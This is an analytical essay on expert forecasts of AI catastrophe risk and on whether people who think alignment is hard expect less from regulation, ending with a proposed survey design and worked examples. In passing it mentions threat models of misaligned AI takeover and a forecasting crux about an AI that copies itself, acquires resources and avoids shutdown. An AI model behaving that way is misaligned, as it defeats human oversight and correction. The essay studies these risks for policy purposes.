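In an invented example, 100 worlds have slow progress. In 80 of them, the technology was hard to develop, and the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 0.5%. In the other 20, governments restrained companies that could have gone faster, and the risk is 8%. The average risk is 2%, the same as the panel's figure. But in a world that would otherwise have had rapid progress and a 10% risk, restraint lowers the risk by only two points, to 8%, rather than by eight points, to the 2% average.

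A policy could also do more good than the comparison suggests. Governments that agreed on a slowdown might use the time to fund alignment research and inspect data centers, while a natural slowdown might make everyone complacent. The forecasts can't tell us which effect would be larger. (The estimates for the AI 2040 plan and for Greenblatt's plans have a similar problem.)

The forecasts already account for some policy. Some panelists explained that they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Their 10% is therefore the risk that remains after the rules they expect governments to adopt, and it can't be used as a baseline for risk without regulation. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030.

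Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released, but it suggests that governments may act quickly once alarmed.

The panelists' reasons are more useful for this question than the gap between the two scenarios. Both optimists and pessimists argued that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. That supports the general case for seeking more time, but it applies to misuse and accidents as much as to misalignment, and the forecasts don't estimate each risk separately.

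In the same survey, experts' estimates depended heavily on how disaster was defined. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year was 5%, even with rapid progress. The panelists most often expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

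### The forecasts side by side

Each change in the table is measured from no policy to policy, except in the last row, which compares rapid progress with slow. Because the outcomes and time periods differ, only the three changes from the Delphi study can be compared directly across kinds of risk.

| Study | Question | Type of risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Chance of catastrophe within five years, with pragmatic mitigations | Racing | 16.6% to 7% |
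| Saeri and colleagues | The same | Misuse | 21.0% to 12% |
| Saeri and colleagues | The same | Misalignment, from any cause | About 17% to 9% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, biological risk | Chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with over 100,000 deaths, if AI lets half of non-experts make influenza | Misuse | 1.25% to 0.4% a year |
| Uuk and colleagues | Would independent audits before release effectively reduce the risk? | Critical sectors, democracy, bias, and weapons of mass destruction | Size not estimated; 62–87% agreed |
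| Metaculus | Chance of more than ten leading developers in 2030, with hardware policies | Racing, indirectly | 68% to 51% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 panel | Chance by 2100 that AI kills over 10% of people within five years | All AI risks together | 10% to 2%, not the effect of a policy |

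## Do experts who think alignment is hard give policy less credit?

Saeri and colleagues report a larger average fall for racing than for misalignment, but averages can't show whether the experts who think alignment is hardest also expect the least from policy. That would require asking the same people how hard they think alignment is and how much a particular policy would lower the risk. No published study appears to have done this, so the evidence is all indirect.

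*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, by the think tank Rethink Priorities, comes closest to answering this question. In late 2022, 107 people who knew the field estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 governance goals. But a person's total risk estimate doesn't measure how hard they think alignment is, since someone who puts the risk at 30% might mainly fear terrorists using AI. Approving of funding for a goal is also different from estimating what the funding would achieve. Rethink Priorities shares the results on request instead of publishing them, and the survey took place before the release of ChatGPT changed what seemed politically possible.

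### Worried people who want more policy work

Fifty-nine people who work on existential risk answered a survey in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

The organizers also asked respondents to choose, from 14 kinds of work, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of respondents (about nine people).

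This group's answers count against the idea that worry about AI makes people give up on policy. They are weaker evidence about support for ordinary rules, because someone could choose "policy and governance" with either a licensing law or a worldwide moratorium in mind. MIRI's leaders, who are more worried than most of the respondents, also put policy first, because they want a halt. One respondent wanted a separate category for slowdowns, pauses and moratoriums, and would have given it "much more".

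The choices also don't show how much each kind of work reduces the risk in total. Suppose technical research removes 40% of the risk but already has nearly all the money it can use, so another $10 million would remove only 0.1%. Advocacy could never remove more than 5%, but it has so little money that the same $10 million would remove 1%. A respondent who believed this should choose advocacy, even though technical research removes at least eight times as much risk in total.

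Some respondents chose with a particular event in mind. One wanted to lay the groundwork for a good response to a non-existential crisis. That person could think today's bills are nearly useless and still want much more money for advocacy.

The answers about misalignment were also mixed. The average answer on whether to spend more or less on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), but 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more spent on the danger of people using AI to seize power. Those who gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do more than 90% of today's jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected this later leaned towards less. So timelines seem to affect what people want to fund, however hard they think alignment is.

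Critics questioned how well the sample represents the field. One argued that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas that covers perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. The organizers had then, this critic said, given them influential memos promoting the danger of human takeover. An organizer replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos got attention, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading much. Another critic named five groups whose leading thinkers a survey should include, among them MIRI, academic machine learning researchers and Pause AI campaigners. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented.

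This criticism matters because MIRI and Pause AI include many of the people to whom the proposed explanation would most clearly apply. If few of them attended, the survey could easily miss a real link between alignment pessimism and doubts about ordinary rules. The attendees did disagree in their memos about how well alignment is going. A survey question about this would have allowed a rough comparison with their choices.

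### Why RAND's experts rated mandates low

The research organization RAND asked more directly about laws in a Delphi study in January and February 2025. It asked 24 experts based in the United States whether each of 11 categories of legal and policy measures could encourage behavior that makes an AI catastrophe less likely. The catastrophes included cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the study.

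The experts considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising, and preferred voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. At first this seems to support MIRI's doubts about ordinary rules.

The experts preferred voluntary standards to mandatory ones, so their main doubts were probably about the government or the effects of compulsion rather than about a lack of technical knowledge. Both kinds of standard need the same technical knowledge, because either way somebody has to write down what a safe developer does. Experts who thought nobody knew what to write should have rated both kinds badly.

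Other findings point to politics too. The experts thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, and Romanosky and colleagues advise decision-makers to concentrate on measures that don't need it. The experts also became more skeptical about the feasibility of most categories over the three rounds. This may be partly because President Trump took office and revoked Biden's order on AI safety during the same weeks.

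ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a brief outside summary of the study, likewise describes the obstacles to mandatory measures as political and practical. It also reports that the experts expected the measures to work better on AI developers (average rating 3.3) than on malicious users (2.3). This would count against the view that ordinary rules help most against misuse, although a rule can stop a terrorist by changing what a developer does. The summary deserves little weight because it gives the number of experts as 16 instead of 24.

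Uuk and colleagues got nearly the opposite result for independent audits before release, which more than 40% of their experts included in their preferred combination of measures. But those experts were assuming a well-enforced law, whereas RAND's had to consider whether one was feasible. The two groups were also different people, so the results are only roughly comparable. Still, a low rating for audits could easily come from someone who thinks alignment is easy but has little hope that Congress will act.

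### What would change a forecaster's mind

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues paid 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, to work out why they disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study, which ran in April and May 2023, defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

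The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. For each question, they estimated the probability of a yes and what the risk would be if the answer was yes. The researchers could then calculate the participant's risk estimate if the answer was no, because the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to the participant's current estimate.

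One of their examples is a concerned participant who starts at 25%, gives a 20% chance of a yes, and would then lower the estimate to 6.2%. If the answer is no, the estimate must be

(25% − 0.2 × 6.2%) ÷ 0.8 = 29.7%

A yes would therefore lower this person's estimate by about 19 points, and a no would raise it by about five. Rosenberg and colleagues call the expected size of such a change the *value of information*. By this measure, a discovery is a poor crux if it would greatly change someone's opinion but almost certainly won't happen.

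A second measure, the *value of discrimination*, is how much the answer to a question should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical skeptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

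The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in its study, the questions most informative to the concerned group tended to be about alignment and alignment research. For the skeptics, they were more often about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power. Alignment therefore seems to be a crux for how large the concerned group thinks the risk is. The rankings don't show whether it is also a crux for how much they think a law would help. How well society would respond to the danger was another main source of disagreement between the two groups.

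Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates during the study, and three of the six gave policy responses as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because they had come to think countries were more likely to coordinate to slow or stop AI research. This participant was crediting policy with buying time, as one would expect from a pessimist.

Another lowered their risk estimate from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which had hardly figured in the original estimate. They now thought it somewhat likely that at least the EU and the US would adopt rules that meaningfully reduce the risk. The three-point fall is a seventh of the starting risk. If "somewhat likely" meant a 60% chance, and the original estimate left regulation out entirely, adopting the rules would remove about 24% of the risk, because 60% of 24% is about a seventh. The invented alignment pessimist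 expected the licensing bill to remove 11% of the risk, and the biosecurity specialist expected it to remove 29%.

So at least one very worried participant gave regulation substantial credit. The concerned group as a whole counted the difficulty of alignment among the best arguments for its view, but it isn't clear how hard this participant thought alignment was. Someone at 21% might have been worried mostly about careless companies.

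Other comments show why a correlation between doubts about alignment and doubts about policy would be hard to interpret. One concerned participant wrote that alignment looks really hard and that "civilizational coordination also looks hard". The skeptics generally expected people to solve alignment, and one of them thought AI experts "understate the likely extent of guardrails". If people who are optimistic about engineers are usually optimistic about institutions too, a survey could find that alignment pessimists expect little from licensing even if their doubts about alignment aren't the cause.

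The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* package contains each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias, so anyone can check whether the participants whose estimates depend most on alignment also react least to any policy questions. But with only 11 participants in the concerned group, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.6 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a moderate link could easily go undetected.

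### Tools and agents

Wanting AI to arrive later may be related to expecting a law to help, though they are separate views. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster saw future AIs as tools without goals of their own, thought others overstated the catastrophic risks, and believed we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. People in the other expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

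People in different clusters tended to disagree about when to build AI that is better than the best human scientists. Those who wanted it soon agreed more that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement, compared with 1.8 for those who wanted it never to be built. This is consistent with the idea that people who doubt we can control AI prefer to delay it.

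However, only 7% of respondents never wanted such a system, so the 1.8 average comes from a handful of people. About one in ten invitees took part, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship program. Field asked about preferences, not about what any policy would achieve. A respondent could want to delay AI to protect jobs, or could doubt that the off switch would work and still think that training will usually give AIs the right goals.

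People who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AIs more capable than their supervisors, were also less likely to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (15%, compared with 41% of the rest). Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. Worry about AI may also lead people to read the research.

### Earlier surveys

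Some older surveys came close to measuring route shares. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger asked people working on long-term AI risk in May 2021 how likely the future was to lose most of its potential value because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research, and how likely it was to do so because AI systems hadn't done what the people deploying them intended. The median answers from 44 respondents were 20% for the first reason and 30% for the second. "Enough" research meant a huge effort, such as 10,000 top researchers working for 200 years before the first human-level AI.

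The difference between the two answers is roughly the misalignment risk that even this much research wouldn't prevent. One respondent, who answered 26% and 66%, gave three reasons for the gap. Developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, those who accepted the burden of alignment might lose out to competitors, or alignment might be impossible. In the first two cases, developers mostly skip precautions, but in the third, alignment remains unsolved, so we can't calculate how much risk comes from each route by subtracting one answer from the other.

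Another respondent, who answered 25% and 30%, argued that a civilization willing to pause everything for such a large research project would have enough slack to remove "the vast majority" of existential risk from AI. The comment is unusual in addressing both how much risk comes from too little research and how much a society willing to pause could reduce it. By this account, someone who attributes most misalignment risk to missing research can also expect measures that buy time to be very effective.

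In an August 2020 survey, 75 researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among several scenarios, including war and misuse. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios that involved misaligned AI. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Experts therefore divide the risk very differently, as the proposed explanation requires. But the organizers deliberately left out interventions, so the survey can't show whether the other half of the explanation is true.

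In October 2023, the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, questioned a broader group of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Many of the questions went to only some of them. Of those asked about a version of the alignment problem, 57% called it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. On another question, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

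If both sets of answers represent the same group of researchers, at least 22% must think alignment is unusually hard without preferring a slowdown, because the 57% who think it is unusually hard and the 65% who don't prefer a slowdown add up to 122%. For these people, difficulty alone evidently isn't a reason to want more time. They may think "harder" means a few extra years of work, or expect the work to go better with more capable models, as Belrose does.

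### Other reasons to expect little from a law

Several other beliefs could produce or hide the pattern the explanation predicts, so a researcher would need to measure each one or hold it constant.

| Belief | How it could mislead a researcher | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | A person who starts at 80% can expect a larger drop in points but a smaller share of the risk removed | Record the starting risk and report both measures |
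| Timelines | A person who expects dangerous AI next year may think any law will come too late | State when the law takes effect and ask when dangerous AI will arrive |
| Trust in government | People who doubt alignment may also doubt agencies | Ask how well the same agency would enforce a rule with a known technical solution, such as DNA screening |
| Expected enforcement | One person imagines surprise inspections, another an unread form | Describe the enforcement, or ask for estimates with strong and weak versions |
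| The imagined policy | "Regulation" can mean a reporting duty or a treaty with China | Give everyone the same text |

These beliefs can also affect one another, so comparing only people with the same timelines could hide part of the effect, as it could with trust in government. It is better to record timelines and check whether the result depends on them than simply to adjust for them.

### How to test the claim directly

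A good test would ask each person for the parts of the calculation as well as the final answer. It could go like this:

1. Everyone reads the same two-page description of a licensing law. It says which models the law covers, what evidence the agency needs before it approves one, how many staff it has, when the law takes effect and what other countries do.
2. Each person estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 without the law, using one definition of catastrophe. They then divide that risk among unsolved alignment, skipped precautions, misuse and everything else.
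3. They estimate how much of the risk from each source the law would remove.
4. They separately estimate the total risk with the law in force.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 after supposing that alignment needs much less work than they thought, then about as much as careful developers could manage with some extra time, and finally much more.
6. They repeat the exercise for a 20-year international halt.

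The description should say that the law passed for an unrelated reason, perhaps as part of a bargain over taxes. Otherwise, people might take its passage as a sign that governments are alarmed. Someone who thinks the law could never pass must still say what it would do if it passed.

Step 4 checks whether a person's answers are consistent. If someone's shares and efficacies imply an 11% cut by the route-share formula, but their direct estimates imply 30%, the interviewer can show them both figures and ask which they believe. Some differences are legitimate, because the formula ignores how the dangers interact.

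The hardest step is probably dividing misalignment risk between skipped precautions and unsolved alignment. Bensinger's respondents interpreted his questions in many different ways, so a short practice case would help. For example, participants could read about the company that leaves an expensive monitoring tool switched off and say how they would divide the resulting risk. If their answers differ widely, they may mean different things by the same route shares.

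Step 5 is the most important because it compares each person with themselves, so their timelines and their trust in government stay roughly the same while the supposed difficulty changes. It also relies on people imagining a level of difficulty instead of being persuaded of it, which is sensible because Field found that reading a short article about AI safety hardly changed experts' opinions. The study should include at least three levels of difficulty, since comparing only "easy" with "very hard" could miss a large effect in between.

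This approach also needs fewer people. Suppose the share of risk that people expect the law to remove is five percentage points lower on average when alignment is very hard than when it is moderately hard, and the standard deviation of these differences is ten points. About 32 participants would then give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A survey looking for a correlation of −0.3 between beliefs about difficulty and faith in the law would need about 85 participants, and it wouldn't show that one belief caused the other.

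Participants may guess the purpose of the study and give the answers they think the researchers want. To limit this, the researchers could ask people to suppose other things, such as dangerous AI arriving ten years later or an agency twice as competent, and randomize the order of the questions. If every supposition changed the estimates by about the same amount, the participants might just be reacting to being asked. If the question about competence changed the estimates far more than the one about alignment, that would count against the explanation.

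Step 6 separates doubts about ordinary rules from doubts about governance in general. If the explanation is right, alignment pessimists will expect little from the licensing law but much more from the halt. Someone who expects little from either may distrust governments, or think alignment is impossible however long people work on it.

### A worked disagreement

Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, take this test. Anna thinks alignment is very hard, while Ben thinks it is manageable. Here are their invented answers about the licensing law:

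| Source of risk | Anna's share | Anna's efficacy | Ben's share | Ben's efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved alignment | 70% | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| Skipped precautions | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Misuse | 10% | 30% | 40% | 45% |

Anna expects the law to remove 10.5% of the total risk, and Ben expects 37%. They are 26.5 points apart.

If Anna adopts Ben's shares but keeps her own efficacies, her estimate rises to 21%, so the shares account for 10.5 points of the gap and the efficacies for the other 16. But if she adopts Ben's efficacies first, her estimate rises to 23%, which leaves 14 points for the shares. Because the split depends on the order, the usual solution is to average the two results. This gives the shares 12.25 points, or 46% of the gap, and the efficacies 14.25 points, or 54%.

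Of the efficacy part's 14.25 points, 4.5 come from the experts' disagreement about how well the law works against unsolved alignment. The other 9.75 come from their disagreement about how well it works against skipped precautions and misuse, which is probably mostly a disagreement about the agency. So even if beliefs about alignment explained every difference in the experts' shares, they would account for only about 63% of the gap.

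This arithmetic shows where Anna and Ben differ but not why. For example, Anna might give misuse a small share because she thinks terrorists are incompetent. Her answers in step 5 are a better guide to her reasons.

Suppose Anna starts with a total risk of 50%, with 35 points from unsolved alignment, 10 from skipped precautions and 5 from misuse. The interviewer then asks her to assume that alignment is only moderately hard. She lowers the risk from unsolved alignment to 7.5 points. She raises the risk from skipped precautions to 12.5 points, because a careful company would now prevent some disasters that nobody could have prevented before. Misuse stays at 5 points, so her total falls to 25%. Unsolved alignment now makes up 30% of that total, skipped precautions 50% and misuse 20%. She also thinks the law would remove 10% of the remaining unsolved-alignment risk instead of 5%.

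Anna now expects the law to remove 19% of the total risk, up from 10.5%, which closes about a third of the gap between her estimate and Ben's. In percentage points, though, her estimate of the law's effect has fallen slightly, from 5.25 to 4.75, because there is less risk to remove. If a study recorded only percentage points, her belief about alignment would appear to have hardly mattered.

The interviewer can also ask her to suppose that the agency is as good as Ben thinks. She then uses his estimates of how effective it is against skipped precautions and misuse, but keeps her own estimate for unsolved alignment.

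| What Anna supposes | Risk the law removes | Part of the gap with Ben that closes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10.5% | |
| Alignment is moderately hard | 19% | 32% |
| The agency is as good as Ben thinks | 16% | 21% |
| Both | 32% | 81% |

The two suppositions together close much more of the gap than the sum of their separate effects. If alignment is only moderately hard, more of the danger comes from companies skipping precautions, and a good agency can do a lot about that. If Anna thinks alignment is nearly hopeless, the quality of the agency matters much less to her. A study that changed only one belief at a time could therefore make neither seem very important, even though Anna would have to change her mind about both to agree with Ben.
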